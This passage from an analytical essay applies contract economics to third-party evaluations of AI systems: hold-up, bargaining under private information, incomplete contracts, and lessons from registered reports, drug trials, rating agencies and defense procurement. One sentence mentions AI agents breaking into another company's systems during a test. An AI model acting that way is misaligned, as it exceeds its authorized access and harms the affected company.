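This assumes that the evaluator's gain of 10 includes the benefit to the audience. Suppose instead that the evaluator is a firm that gains only 3 in reputation from publishing a flaw, and that the other 7 goes to people outside the negotiation. Publishing then leaves the owner and the evaluator jointly worse off by 3, so they will agree not to publish, even though publication would produce a net gain of 4 for everyone combined.

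An early promise to publish does not always protect the audience either, because the two signatories can rewrite it. In the original example the promise is safe, because the owner would pay at most 6 to cancel it and the evaluator would want at least 10. But the evaluation firm that gains only 3 from publishing would accept 4.5 to drop the clause, which would leave both signatories 1.5 better off. To survive *renegotiation*, a change of terms that both signatories agree to later, the clause needs someone else who can insist on it. An agreement could require every result to go to a regulator at the same time as to the owner, so that the owner could not pay the evaluator to withhold it.

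#### Results that arrive before the insurance

Settling terms before the results are known also lets the parties share risk. In 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that information can leave people worse off if it arrives before they have insured against what it reveals. For example, nobody will insure a house that is known to be on fire. Similarly, an owner that has learned of a flaw from its test results cannot insure against the loss from publishing it.

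Suppose a loss of 6 would push the owner into insolvency, which costs it another 4. With full publication, the owner gains 2 four times in five and loses 10 one time in five, so it expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4 and refuses. Before the test, an insurer could cover the loss of 6 for a premium of 1.2, the average payout. The owner would then expect 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4 and sign. After a bad result, the insurer would charge 6 for the same cover. An insured owner has less reason to avoid flaws, so insurers would leave part of the loss with the owner. They would also worry about owners that already suspect a flaw.

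### When each side learns its own stake

The equal split at a price of 8 requires each side to know what publication is worth to the other. In practice, the owner may know much better than the evaluator how many customers it would lose, and the evaluator may know better how much a finding matters to the people it serves. Each then has a reason to misstate what publication is worth to it. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no bargaining procedure can fully overcome this problem when a seller and a buyer each privately know what an object is worth to them. Here the owner is the seller, the evaluator is the buyer, and the object is the right to publish a flaw.

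An ideal procedure would meet four conditions:

- Each side does best by stating its true stake, if it expects the other to do so.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part, whatever its own stake turns out to be.
- They publish whenever the evaluator's gain exceeds the owner's loss, and only then.
- No outsider adds money.

Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure meets all four conditions if the ranges of possible stakes overlap and every value within each range is possible. To see why, suppose the evaluator would gain 10 from publication and the owner would lose 6, and a broker sets prices to get truthful reports from both. To stop the owner from overstating its loss, the broker pays it the evaluator's 10, which does not depend on the owner's claim. To stop the evaluator from understating its gain, the broker charges it the owner's 6. Both now tell the truth, but the broker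 has paid out 10 and collected 6, so it loses 4, the entire net gain from publication.

If both stakes are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, such a broker loses 1/6 on average, and Myerson and Satterthwaite found that no ideal procedure needs a smaller subsidy. Without a subsidy, the best procedure reaches agreement only when the evaluator's gain exceeds the owner's loss by at least 1/4. This gives the parties an average gain of 9/64, about 84% of the possible 1/6. They miss only deals with small gains, but publication is worthwhile in half of all cases, and the parties fail to agree in 44% of those.

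Ordinary bargaining rules achieve this best result. In Chatterjee and Samuelson's game, both sides name a price simultaneously and trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. If the loss and the gain can each be anywhere from 0 to 20, the owner asks for two thirds of its loss plus 5, and the evaluator offers two thirds of its gain plus 1.67. With a loss of 6 and a gain of 10, the owner asks for 9 and the evaluator offers 8.33, so there is no deal and the flaw stays secret, although both would have gained at a price of 8. A broker who wants a profit makes the result worse. The most profitable broker arranges a deal only when the evaluator's gain exceeds the owner's loss by at least 10, which eliminates half of the possible gains from trade.

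#### What the parties can do by agreeing sooner

A scheme that d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet published in 1979 does secure the whole gain, provided that the parties sign before they learn their stakes. Each side later states its stake, they publish if the evaluator's gain is the larger, and each pays for the average effect that its own claim has on the other. On the scale from 0 to 20, with *v* for the gain that the evaluator states and *c* for the loss that the owner states, a version of this scheme that divides the gain equally has the evaluator pay the owner

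5 + (*v*² − *c*²)/40

The term *v*²/40 is the average loss that the evaluator's claim causes the owner, because a higher claim makes publication more likely. The term *c*²/40 is the average gain that the owner's claim denies the evaluator. Neither side can profit by exaggerating, because each pays exactly the average harm its claim does to the other. If the evaluator gains 10 from publication and the owner loses 6, the evaluator pays 6.6 and publishes. If the gain is 6 and the loss is 10, the evaluator pays 3.4 and publishes nothing.

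Parties who sign before learning their own stakes each expect to gain 1.67 from every flaw. But an evaluator that already knows its gain is only 5 expects to lose under the scheme, as does an owner that knows its loss would be 15, so both would refuse it. Myerson and Satterthwaite require that everyone be willing to take part even after learning their own stake. Signing early relaxes this condition.

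Another remedy is to divide the right to decide. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) considers partners who jointly own an asset, each of whom privately knows what it is worth to them. They can always get it to the partner who values it most, as long as no partner starts with too large a share. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, one side has so much to gain from holding out because it owns everything.

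An evaluation agreement can split control over publication by letting a coin toss settle any deadlock. Suppose each side submits a sealed bid, and the higher bidder decides whether to publish but pays the other side half of the average bid. With stakes between 0 and 20, each does best to bid two thirds of its stake plus 3.33. An owner that would lose 6 from publication bids 7.33. An evaluator that would gain 10 bids 10, publishes, and pays the owner 4.33. The evaluator keeps 5.67, against an average of 5 from the coin toss, and the owner loses 1.67 instead of an average of 3. If one test in five finds a flaw, the evaluator earns an average of 1.13 per test, which makes testing just worth its cost of 1. But the owner has to accept the coin toss before it knows of any flaw, because afterwards it would prefer a rule that nothing is published in a deadlock.

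Both remedies require a payment after the result is known. An early promise to publish every flaw does not, and it may lose little value by comparison. Suppose the owner's loss can be anywhere between 0 and 12 and the evaluator's gain anywhere between 0 and 20, so the averages are again 6 and 10. Publishing every flaw yields 4 on average. A perfect decision in each case would yield 5.2, and the best possible bargaining with payments would yield about 4.6. Bargaining without payments yields nothing, because no owner accepts a loss for free. The evaluator needs 5 from each flaw to break even, so even 4.6 is too little to support the test unless the owner contributes to its cost.

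#### How far the theorem reaches

Myerson and Satterthwaite give a case in which their result fails. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 leads to trade exactly when trade is efficient. Parties whose stakes can take only a few commonly known values can therefore do better than the theorem suggests. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2014) drops the assumption that an extra dollar is worth the same to people however much money they have, and finds that efficient trade is sometimes possible. The paper also cites an earlier finding that, if the expected gains are large, a third party with no private information can make efficient trade possible by absorbing the difference between what one side pays and the other receives. A foundation that funds evaluations could be that third party.

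Prices fixed in advance also do fairly well. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, shows that a well-chosen fixed price captures at least half of the possible gains from trade if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. If cost and value are each spread evenly between 0 and 20, a fixed price of 10 captures three quarters. The parties can write such a price into the agreement before the test and avoid bargaining, but it is still a payment for a finding.

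### When the owner already knows something

An owner that has run its own tests already has an opinion about its system when it negotiates. In the worked example, it accepts full publication without a payment only if it thinks the system is at least 75% likely to be sound. Suppose that half of 1,000 owners put the chance at 0.95 and half at 0.65, and that each group is right on average. The overall chance is still 0.8, so there are 200 flawed systems. A confident owner expects 8 × 0.95 − 6 = 1.6 and signs, while a doubtful one expects 8 × 0.65 − 6 = −0.8 and refuses.

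The evaluator then tests 500 systems and finds 25 flaws, one eighth of the total. The other 175 are in the systems of owners who did not sign. An evaluator that assumed the signers were like the average owner would have expected to gain 1 per test. It instead loses 0.5 per test, because the owners with the least to find are the ones who sign. It therefore needs to charge them a fee.

Deferring the decision on publication until the results are known brings back the owners who doubt their systems. If the evaluator can buy consent for 8, an owner nets 2 whether its system is sound or flawed, so its private opinion of the system no longer affects its decision. Every owner signs, even after paying a flat fee of 1 towards the test, and all 200 flaws become public. The evaluator averages 0.2 × 2 + 1 − 1 = 0.4.

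If nobody may pay for consent, the owners still all sign, because they can hide whatever the test finds. Even a doubtful owner would pay a fee of 1.1 for the test, since it expects 0.65 × 2 = 1.3 from a clean result, as long as the audience infers little from an owner's silence. The evaluator finds 200 flaws and publishes none. Deferral could still be better, because owners can repair the flaws they know about. If a repair does as much good as publication, deferral prevents more harm than early terms, under which 25 flaws are published, whenever owners repair more than one in eight of the 200 they hide.

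#### Getting doubtful owners to sign early

An evaluator can also attract doubtful owners by paying them a fixed amount whatever the result. If it pays every owner slightly more than 0.8 for taking part, all of them sign and it still expects to earn nearly 0.2 per owner. But it earns more, nearly 0.55 per owner across the whole group, by charging the confident owners almost 1.6 and ignoring the others. An evaluator that tries to maximize its own earnings will therefore tend to examine the systems that least need examining.

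Signing earlier costs less. Before the owners run their own tests, all of them accept full publication without a payment, and all 200 flaws become public. An agreement that covers the next version of a product, which the owner has not built yet, would have this advantage over one that covers the version it is about to sell. Owners that later become doubtful would pay up to 0.8 to leave, so leaving has to cost them more than that, through either a penalty or an announcement that they left.

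#### Clauses that nobody dares to propose

An owner with private knowledge must also consider what its requests reveal. Rasmusen gives the example of an athlete who asks his employer for extra health insurance. The employer may conclude that he is unwell and offer a lower salary, so he may prefer not to ask. Similarly, an industrial buyer that wants a guaranteed monthly quantity may reveal that it has no other supplier.

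Spier (1992), in *Incomplete Contracts and Signaling*, shows that a gap in a contract can be a signal. In her model, drafting or enforcing a clause costs something, and contracts have more gaps when one side has private information than when both know everything. In the worked example, suppose an owner wants the right to a silent exit, and drafting the clause costs 0.2. The right saves the owner 6 whenever there is a flaw, so it is worth 0.3 to a confident owner and 2.1 to a doubtful one. If everybody knew which owner was which, both would ask for it. But if appearing confident is worth 1 to an owner, the confident one leaves the clause out and the doubtful one still asks for it.

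An agreement can leave out terms on exit, or on what happens after a serious finding, even when both sides have thought about them, because asking for such a clause can raise suspicion. The omission does little harm if the owner really has nothing to fear, but more if the owner has an ordinary reason for wanting the clause and drops it to avoid suspicion. A standard form that already contains the clause avoids this problem because nobody has to ask for it.

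### The three cases compared

The table's figures come from the worked example. The middle row gives average amounts per flaw, where the owner's loss ranges from 0 to 12 and the evaluator's gain from 0 to 20.

| Who knows what | Early promise to publish everything | Bargaining afterwards, with payments | Bargaining afterwards, without payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the result beforehand, and both sides see it | Both sign, and every flaw comes out | Every flaw comes out, if the owner has paid towards the test in advance | No test, unless someone else covers its cost |
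| Each side privately learns its own stake afterwards | 4 out of a possible 5.2 | At most about 4.6 out of 5.2, and only if the owner has paid towards the test in advance | Nothing |
| The owner already has an opinion of its system | Doubtful owners refuse, and 25 flaws out of 200 come out | All owners sign and all 200 flaws come out, if they pay a fee | All owners sign if they can hide flaws, and no flaw comes out |

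Deferral looks best where payments are possible and the owner already knows something. Independence rules usually exclude payments, so the right-hand column describes most real evaluations better. There, deferral helps only through the repairs that owners make in private. An early promise is better in the other two cases, and a fee, a penalty or an earlier signing date can improve it in the third.

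### Terms that nobody can write in advance

Parties who settle terms early have to describe what they want to happen, which they may not be able to foresee. An agreement from a few years ago could hardly have provided for AI agents that break into another company's systems during a test. Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it leaves out contingencies that matter to the parties. In Oliver Hart and John Moore's influential 1988 model of such contracts, a buyer and a seller cannot write down every contingency, and they renegotiate once they see how things stand. They invest too little beforehand because each expects to lose part of the return. An evaluator that expects to pay 8 for consent has much the same reason to invest too little.

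Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, object to this reasoning. They argue that if the parties can work out how an incomplete contract will affect their payoffs, they must be able to foresee those payoffs, so they can contract on them and fill in the physical details later. In the simplest version, a buyer needs one unit of some good worth *v*, but cannot say in advance which good it will be. The contract lets the seller describe a good when the time comes, and the buyer pays *v* if she accepts it and nothing if she refuses. This gives the seller a strong incentive to offer the right good.

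Their general scheme uses challenges to keep people honest. Applied to an evaluation, it might run as follows:

1. Before the test, the parties agree that the owner may withhold any passage that would cost it more than the passage is worth to readers.
2. After the test, the owner lists the passages it wants to withhold and states what each would cost it, say 5.
3. The evaluator can challenge a figure, which costs the owner a heavy fine. It offers the owner a choice between publishing the passage in return for 4 and keeping it secret for nothing.
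4. If the owner takes the 4, it has shown that the passage never cost it 5. If it chooses secrecy, the challenge fails and the evaluator pays a fine of twice the size to an outsider.

Nobody gains by lying or by challenging an honest claim, so in theory nobody ever pays a fine. But the scheme is vulnerable to renegotiation, because when a fine is about to go to an outsider, both parties would rather cancel it and share the money. The owner might then want an honest challenge to fail so that it can collect part of the fine. Maskin and Tirole accept that renegotiation is common in practice, and show that the scheme can still work if the parties dislike risk. The challenger then pays the other side a fine of random size, chosen so that the gamble is worth nothing to the recipient but still hurts the payer.

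Hart and Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model meant to give the theory a rigorous footing. Maskin and Tirole describe it as one of several special settings in which the best possible contract is no contract at all. In *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (2002), Maskin still disputed the foundations, although he valued what the theory had taught economists about ownership. According to a textbook supplement from the Japanese publisher Yuhikaku, nobody observes schemes like Maskin and Tirole's in real economies. The supplement also describes Hart's later answer, which relies on psychology. People treat the contract as a reference point and may deliberately do worse work if they feel they got less than it entitled them to. If such resentment is serious, a fixed price is better than one the parties settle later. An evaluator that feels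 cheated over redactions could put less effort into the next test.

Maskin and Tirole's scheme can recover only facts that still affect somebody's payoff, and this limit is the most useful part of their argument for an evaluation. They imagine a worker whose widget comes out blue if he worked and red if he shirked, while its quality depends partly on luck. A contract that mentions color can pay him for blue widgets and protect him from bad luck. If the parties did not think of color beforehand, they cannot bring it in later, because by then the color affects neither party's payoff. His pay then has to depend on quality, so he bears the risk.

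Once an evaluator's report is out, the hours spent on it don't affect anyone's payoff, so the parties have to decide beforehand what will count as evidence of the work, such as test logs. They can decide later whether to publish a disputed paragraph, because its publication still matters to both of them.

Trade secrets are especially hard to define in advance. *Unforeseen Contingencies*, a separate paper with a similar title, describes people who can calculate their expected gain from sharing a risk but cannot describe the relevant events, because the best contract depends on the fine detail of each situation. Whether a sentence gives away a secret similarly depends on what competitors already know and what the rest of the report reveals. A list of forbidden topics will therefore forbid too much in some cases and too little in others.

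### Settling the judge and the standard first

The parties can instead decide early who will judge such questions and by what standard, and leave decisions about individual passages until they have a draft. Tirole (1999) argues in *Incomplete Contracts* that even the theory of complete contracts may be able to explain arrangements that mainly settle authority, so this approach need not be just a fallback for parties who cannot foresee every question.

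To test it on the worked example, suppose that 2 of the owner's loss of 6 comes from trade secrets in the report, and that removing them costs the evaluator and its audience only 1. Publishing a flaw then costs the owner 4 and is worth 9 to the evaluator. If a neutral judge removes the secrets and nothing else, the payoffs are:

- Owner: 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = **0.8**
- Evaluator: 0.2 × 9 − 1 = **0.8**
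- Together: **1.6**, against 1.4 if they publish everything

The judge does not need to know either side's stake, so there is less room for the exaggeration that spoils bargaining. The arrangement also draws in more owners, because an owner now gains from signing if it is more than two thirds sure that its system is sound, instead of three quarters. An owner that is only 65% sure still refuses, but it would expect to lose only 0.1 by signing, instead of 0.8, so a small penalty for refusing would be enough to make it sign.

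The arrangement depends on who judges what is confidential. An owner that makes this decision itself can redact the flaw along with the secrets. The evaluator's expected payoff would then be 0.2 × 9 × (1 − *a*) − 1, where *a* is the share of flaws that the owner hides, and this is positive only while *a* is below 4/9. The arrangement can therefore work if the judge sometimes sides with the owner, but hold-up returns if the owner is the judge and always rules in its own favor. In several of the 2026 agreements, the company makes the first decision on redactions.

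The agreement also needs a rule for when the judge has not ruled by the agreed date. If the evaluator's text stays secret in that case, the owner gains by raising one objection after another. If the text is published, the owner has to raise its serious objections first, but a careless evaluator could publish a real secret. A sensible compromise would be to publish everything except the disputed passages and mark where they were.

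Payments can likewise be fixed in advance and released as the work proceeds. *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design* (Zhang and Fang, 2026) studies contracts that depend on a sign of progress halfway through a project. In its example, a student's program is worth 5 to a teacher if it works. Serious preparation costs the student 1.8 and gives a 90% chance of passing a midterm presentation, after which success is certain. If the teacher pays 2 for passing and 0.1 for the finished program, she expects a profit of 2.66, compared with at most about 2.53 if she pays only for the finished program.

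Paying at the halfway point helps because the midterm result shows whether the student worked. Where the result shows only how promising the project is, Zhang and Fang find that paying for it adds nothing, but that a right to stop the project can still help. An owner could similarly pay an evaluator in stages, first for delivering the test plan and then for the complete logs, since these show the evaluator's effort and don't depend on its findings. The right to stop needs more care because in Zhang and Fang's model it belongs to the party that wants the work done. If the agreement gives it to the owner instead, the owner can end the evaluation at the first bad sign, as it could under a silent exit.

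## Evidence from fields that fix terms before or after results

The case for promising early to publish and deferring only what the parties cannot foresee has so far rested on models with invented payoffs. Journals, drug companies, credit rating agencies and the US Air Force have had to decide when to settle similar terms, and researchers have studied what happened.

### Journals that accept a study before it has results

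A journal editor normally reads a study's results before deciding whether to publish it, and may find a confirmed hypothesis more interesting than a failed one. Under the *Registered Report* format, which the journal *Cortex* introduced in 2013, reviewers judge the question and the methods before the researchers collect any data, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. If the plan passes, the journal guarantees publication whatever the results, provided that the researchers follow the agreed methods. They can make only minor changes to the plan, with the editor's approval, but can add unplanned analyses. More than 300 journals have adopted the format.

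Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

Unpublished failures alone can hardly explain such a large gap. If 44 of every 100 studies really supported their hypothesis and all 44 were published, journals would have to publish only about 2 of the other 56 for 96% of published papers to be positive. Some of the positive results in ordinary papers therefore probably come from researchers who tried several analyses or rewrote the hypothesis after seeing the data. The main threat to the comparison is that the two groups may have tested different kinds of hypotheses. Researchers choose the format themselves, and those who expect to find nothing gain most from a guarantee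 of publication.

In her doctoral thesis, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) partially replicated the study with closer matching. She paired each Registered Report with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period, matched as closely as she could on topic and design, and counted every hypothesis instead of only the first. The gap shrank but remained large. An older set of Registered Reports from a parapsychology journal shows a similar pattern.

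| Study | What it counts | Registered Reports | Ordinary papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Papers whose first hypothesis the results supported | 44% of 71 papers | 96% of 152 papers |
| O'Mahony | Hypotheses at least partly supported, averaged over papers | 46% in 140 papers | 78% in 241 papers |
| *Registered reports* | Statistically significant tests of claimed psychic abilities and related topics | 8% of 131 tests | 28% of 232 tests |

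The parapsychology figures are useful because most scientists think there is no effect to find. If they are right, about 5% of tests should come out significant by chance at the usual threshold. The rate in the Registered Reports is consistent with that, given the sample size, but the rate in the ordinary papers is far higher.

O'Mahony's matching cannot remove differences in why researchers chose the Registered Report format, and she says that establishing cause would take further work. She also looked for hypotheses that researchers had rewritten after seeing the results. She found some in a sample of 12 ordinary papers and none in a sample of 12 Registered Reports, but the samples are too small to show much.

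The available evidence suggests that a guarantee of publication does not make researchers careless, a concern similar to the one that an evaluator with a fixed fee might do less work. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 Registered Reports, which have such a guarantee, with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the Registered Reports much higher for rigor and about the same for novelty. The guarantee may not explain the higher ratings, because reviewers had already gone through the plans and careful researchers may be more likely to choose the format.

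In this arrangement, the researcher is in the evaluator's position, and the journal holds the veto that an access agreement might give to the owner. The evidence supports the prediction that a promise made before the results are known brings out unwelcome ones. It is much less informative about whether owners would make such a promise. A journal loses a few readers at most from a dull result, while the owner loses 6 from a published flaw in the worked example. Self-selection also works in the opposite direction, because a guarantee of publication attracts researchers who doubt their hypothesis but puts off owners who doubt their system.

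### Drug trials in which the company can block publication

Industry-funded drug trials are much closer to an evaluation. The company corresponds to the owner, the doctors who run the trial to the evaluators, and other doctors and their patients to the audience. The parties also sign before anyone knows whether the drug works. But an early contract can still give the company the right to decide about publication later.

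Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues examined the protocols of 44 trials that companies initiated in 1994 and 1995 (*Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg*, the Danish version of a 2006 article). A protocol is the detailed plan that an ethics committee approves. In 22 of the protocols, the company owned the data or had to approve the manuscript, and 18 more contained other constraints on publication. The company could see the data as it accumulated in 16 trials, and in another 16 it could stop the trial at any time for any reason. None of the published trial reports mentioned any of this. The researchers found similar constraints in 44 protocols from 2004.

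The right to stop a trial at any time resembles the silent exit in METR's spring 2026 pilot. A company that can also watch the data come in could stop the trial at the first bad sign. The study's main weakness is that it cannot show how often companies did this. The blog post *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006) explains that the older sample contained only trials that had led to a publication. Any trial whose sponsor had used a veto to prevent all publication would therefore be missing.

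American medical schools gave a more reassuring account of their contracts in a survey that Michelle Mello and two colleagues published in 2005. The survey went to administrators who approve research contracts at 122 schools, of which 107 replied (*A Troubling Study of the Contracts Between Medical Schools and Corporate Research Sponsors*, 2005). Croasdale (2005), in *Drug trial agreements called into question*, reports that most schools no longer let sponsors suppress negative results, although many let them influence publication in other ways. Half would allow the sponsor to write the articles, according to California Healthline's *Many Medical Schools Allow Broad Pharmaceutical Industry Involvement in Clinical Research*.

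The survey recorded what administrators said they would accept, and Mello and her colleagues could not examine the contracts themselves. This may partly explain why the survey results look better than the Danish protocols. The two studies also cover different countries and different documents.

Even an unrestricted right to publish is of little use to researchers who have not seen the evidence. Duke Health reports that, in an earlier survey of agreements for trials run at several hospitals, the median medical center required that authors have access to all the data in only 1% of its agreements, compared with 50% at centers that coordinated such trials. Most agreements gave researchers the data from their own hospital, but that is not enough to check a conclusion the company draws from all the hospitals' data.

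Many unfavorable trials are never published. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials were published, compared with 48% of negative ones. This fits the prediction that unfavorable results stay hidden when their owner sees them before deciding whether to publish. But contract clauses may not be the main cause, because negative results also went unpublished in psychology, where there was usually no company to suppress them.

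#### What registration added

Trial registries ask researchers to state publicly, before the trial, what they will measure. If no results appear, the audience can rule out one innocent explanation, that no trial took place. Since 2007, American law has also required sponsors of many trials to post their results on a public registry, so those sponsors can no longer use a contract to keep the results private.

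Registration does not ensure that researchers report what they promised. *A manifesto for reproducible science* cites a check in which only 13% of trials reported their outcomes exactly as registered. Most left out some registered outcomes and added new ones. In a set of social science experiments with public plans, about 70% of the published reports omitted at least one measured outcome, and the omitted outcomes were much more likely to be negative. These checks measure how well reports matched their plans, not how many trials comply with the law on posting results.

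For a Registered Report, an editor compares the finished paper with the plan and can refuse to publish it. A registry only records the plan, so readers have to make the comparison themselves. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record their plans before testing, but this could fail as registries do if nobody has the job of comparing the plan with the report. Still, a public plan makes the comparison possible, and nobody could have counted the missing outcomes without one.

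### Rating fees that depended on the rating

Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that bundled mortgages into securities could show a planned deal to several credit rating agencies and hire the one whose opinion it preferred. According to *Agencies agree fee reform*, an agency that reviewed a deal but was not hired earned nothing. The bank was the owner, the agency was the evaluator and the investors were the audience. Payment was a deferred term, which the bank settled after it had a good idea of the result.

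In June 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three largest agencies, Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch. CFO, a business magazine, lists the main terms:

- Banks would pay an agency for its initial review whether or not they then chose it to rate the deal.
- Agencies would disclose every deal that banks had submitted for initial review, so that investors could see whether a bank had shopped around.
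- Agencies would receive the results of the checks that banks had made on the mortgages, and would review them before issuing a rating.

Cuomo expected these changes to make the agencies more independent and address a central cause of the market's collapse. The New York Sun's *Cuomo, Wall Street Agree On Mortgage Debt Overhaul* reports that the deal covered only riskier American home loans.

Suppose an initial review costs the agency 1, and the agency earns 4 only if the bank chooses it for the rating. It gains 3 if chosen and loses 1 if not, a difference of 4. If the fee reform has the bank pay 1 for the review and 3 more for the rating, the agency gains 3 or breaks even. It no longer risks losing money on an honest review, but its financial incentive to be generous is still three quarters as large as before. Removing that incentive on this deal would require the bank to pay the whole fee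 for the review, whether or not it then chooses the agency.

A review fee also makes shopping for an evaluator more expensive. The imperfect test in the worked example passes a flawed system 20% of the time, so an owner whose system has failed once can expect 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 from trying another evaluator, if nobody learns of the first attempt. The owner will keep trying if evaluators charge nothing for a failure, but will stop if each attempt costs more than 0.4. A bank selling a large mortgage security could gain far more than that from a better rating, so a modest fee might not deter it.

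*Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) offers some evidence that banks had shopped for ratings before the reform. It examines collateralized debt obligations, securities built from slices of other securities. Slices that only one agency had rated were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, and were downgraded more severely. Shopping would produce this pattern, but the data do not include the opinions that banks rejected. Slices with a single rating may also have been riskier for other reasons, and those rated by Standard & Poor's did particularly badly, which could reflect a fault in that agency's method.

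Evidence on the reform itself is much harder to obtain. Banks had almost stopped issuing securities backed by the riskiest home loans by the time of the agreement, so there were few deals on which to test the reform. New federal rules and investors' loss of trust in ratings soon followed, and their effects would be hard to separate from those of the fee.

Critics at the time doubted that the agreement went far enough. Rhode's *Talk is cheap* reports the objection that the agencies could not be reliable as long as they were paid for their ratings. A fund manager quoted in Jackson (2008), *Cuomo, Rating Agencies Announce Agreement on RMBS; Will Rate Lenders*, supported reform but complained that this one increased the agencies' revenue and excused their past conduct. The case therefore tentatively supports the prediction that a payment settled after the result distorts the result, but it does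 not show how much of the payment has to come earlier to prevent this.

### Engines whose price the parties left open

The Air Force sometimes orders engines years before a factory builds them, when neither side knows what they will cost. Reynolds (1989), in *Relational Contract*, a doctoral thesis, studied how much of the price the two sides settled at signing. He spent 81 days at the Air Force office that buys engines, where he read 13 contracts and about 1,500 modifications to them. They covered 44 purchases of engines for a single type of aircraft, made between 1970 and 1987 from two manufacturers. He ranked the prices from loosest to tightest, and the main types were these:

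| Type of price | Settled at signing | Settled later |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive price with successive targets | Initial targets for cost and profit, a ceiling, and a rule for sharing overruns | Firm targets, then the final cost and price |
| Incentive price with a firm target | Firm targets, a ceiling and the sharing rule | The final cost, which determines the price |
| Not-to-exceed price | A ceiling and a date for negotiating | The price itself |
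| Fixed price with economic adjustment | The price and a formula tied to wages or materials | Nothing, because the formula changes the price |
| Firm fixed price | The price | Nothing |

Reynolds gives an example of the second type. An engine has a target cost of $100,000, a target profit of $15,000 and a price ceiling of $125,000, and the Air Force bears 60% of any overrun up to that ceiling. If the engine costs $110,000 to build, the manufacturer's profit falls from $15,000 to $11,000, and the Air Force pays $121,000. At a cost of about $116,700, the price reaches the ceiling, and the manufacturer bears all further costs.

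#### What made the price tighter or looser

Reynolds expected the parties to leave more terms open when delivery was further off and when the technology was less settled, and to fix more terms at signing when the manufacturer had a record of disputes. Similarly, a homeowner might leave changes to the carpets for later with an honest builder, but would want a price for every change in writing from an equally skilled builder known to overcharge.

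His estimates agree with all three expectations. On a nine-step scale, and allowing for a trend over time, four more years until delivery made the price about 1.2 steps looser. So did a hundred more engineering changes to correct faults, his measure of unsettled technology. Five more court or tribunal cases involving the manufacturer and its sister companies made the price about 1.4 steps tighter.

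The sample is small, with only 44 purchases from two manufacturers, and 13 of those purchases fell in the first quarter of 1984. The second manufacturer entered that year, which gave the Air Force more bargaining power and led to tighter prices. The rivalry resembles the one between Pratt & Whitney and General Electric that RAND calls the "Great Engine War", although Reynolds does not name the firms. The first manufacturer's count of recent cases had also risen from 1 in the mid-1970s to 14 by 1984, so the effect of its reputation is hard to separate from the effect of a maturing engine.

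Reynolds's measures are also open to doubt. He counted the engineering changes that came after each purchase, which assumes that the buyers had foreseen them. The middle of his ranking of price types is debatable too. He places not-to-exceed prices above incentive prices because the Air Force used them when costs were better known, but they settle little except a ceiling. When he allowed for the possibility that the parties chose the delivery date and the type of price together, the effects of time and technology disappeared unless he also included the trend. The effect of disputes remained in every version.

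Crocker and Reynolds (1993) studied Air Force engine contracts in *The Efficiency of Incomplete Contracts* and concluded that the parties choose how much to leave open in order to keep the total costs of contracting low. A more complete contract leaves less room to exploit the other side later, but it costs more to design. The pattern of contracts fits this explanation, though the study does not show that the Air Force would have done worse with other contracts.

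Competition can also make a price settled early misleading. *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies* studies a rule that required American defense agencies to advertise certain contracts. Advertising attracted more bidders and lowered the winning price, but it worsened cost overruns and delays. The evidence is convincing for contracts close to the rule's cutoff, but the effects could differ for much larger ones. An owner that awards an evaluation to the cheapest bidder might similarly save on the fee but get worse tests.

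#### How far the engines resemble an evaluation

Some of the Air Force's methods would carry over to an access agreement. In a few purchases, the engines arrived before the two sides had agreed on a firm price, but a price ceiling limited what the manufacturer could demand. An access agreement could similarly cap how long the owner can delay a report, with the parties setting the actual delay once they know the test results. Under federal contracts, disputes also go to boards and courts while the work continues. Evaluators could likewise keep testing while a third party decides whether a passage contains a trade secret.

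Reynolds also cites Paul Joskow's research on coal contracts, in which buyers and sellers made longer commitments when they had invested more in dealing with each other. This fits the hold-up problem. An evaluator that must spend months building tests for one owner's system has a similar reason to want firm terms before it starts.

But the engine contracts deferred only the price, which could be settled with money, and no outside audience was waiting to learn something the manufacturer wanted to hide. The evidence therefore supports leaving the details of access and method open when a system is new, especially if its owner has behaved well before, but it doesn't support leaving open whether a flaw will be published.

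## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

An early promise to publish every flaw protects the audience only if the evaluator looks for flaws and reports them honestly. An owner that has given up its veto over the report can still try to influence the evaluator. How easily it can do so depends on who hires the evaluator, who pays it, and whether anyone checks its work.

### Buying a false report

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes a worker who makes parts, an engineer who checks a sample of them for faults, and a boss who sees only how many parts arrive. If the engineer gets a fixed wage and nobody else can reward him, he has no reason to lie, and the boss learns what the engineer knows by paying only that wage. But if the worker can secretly reward him, the engineer will report few faults whatever he finds, and the two can share the gain. In this extreme case, hiring the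 engineer wastes money. The boss does better if he can also observe something related to quality, such as later breakdowns, and pay the engineer accordingly.

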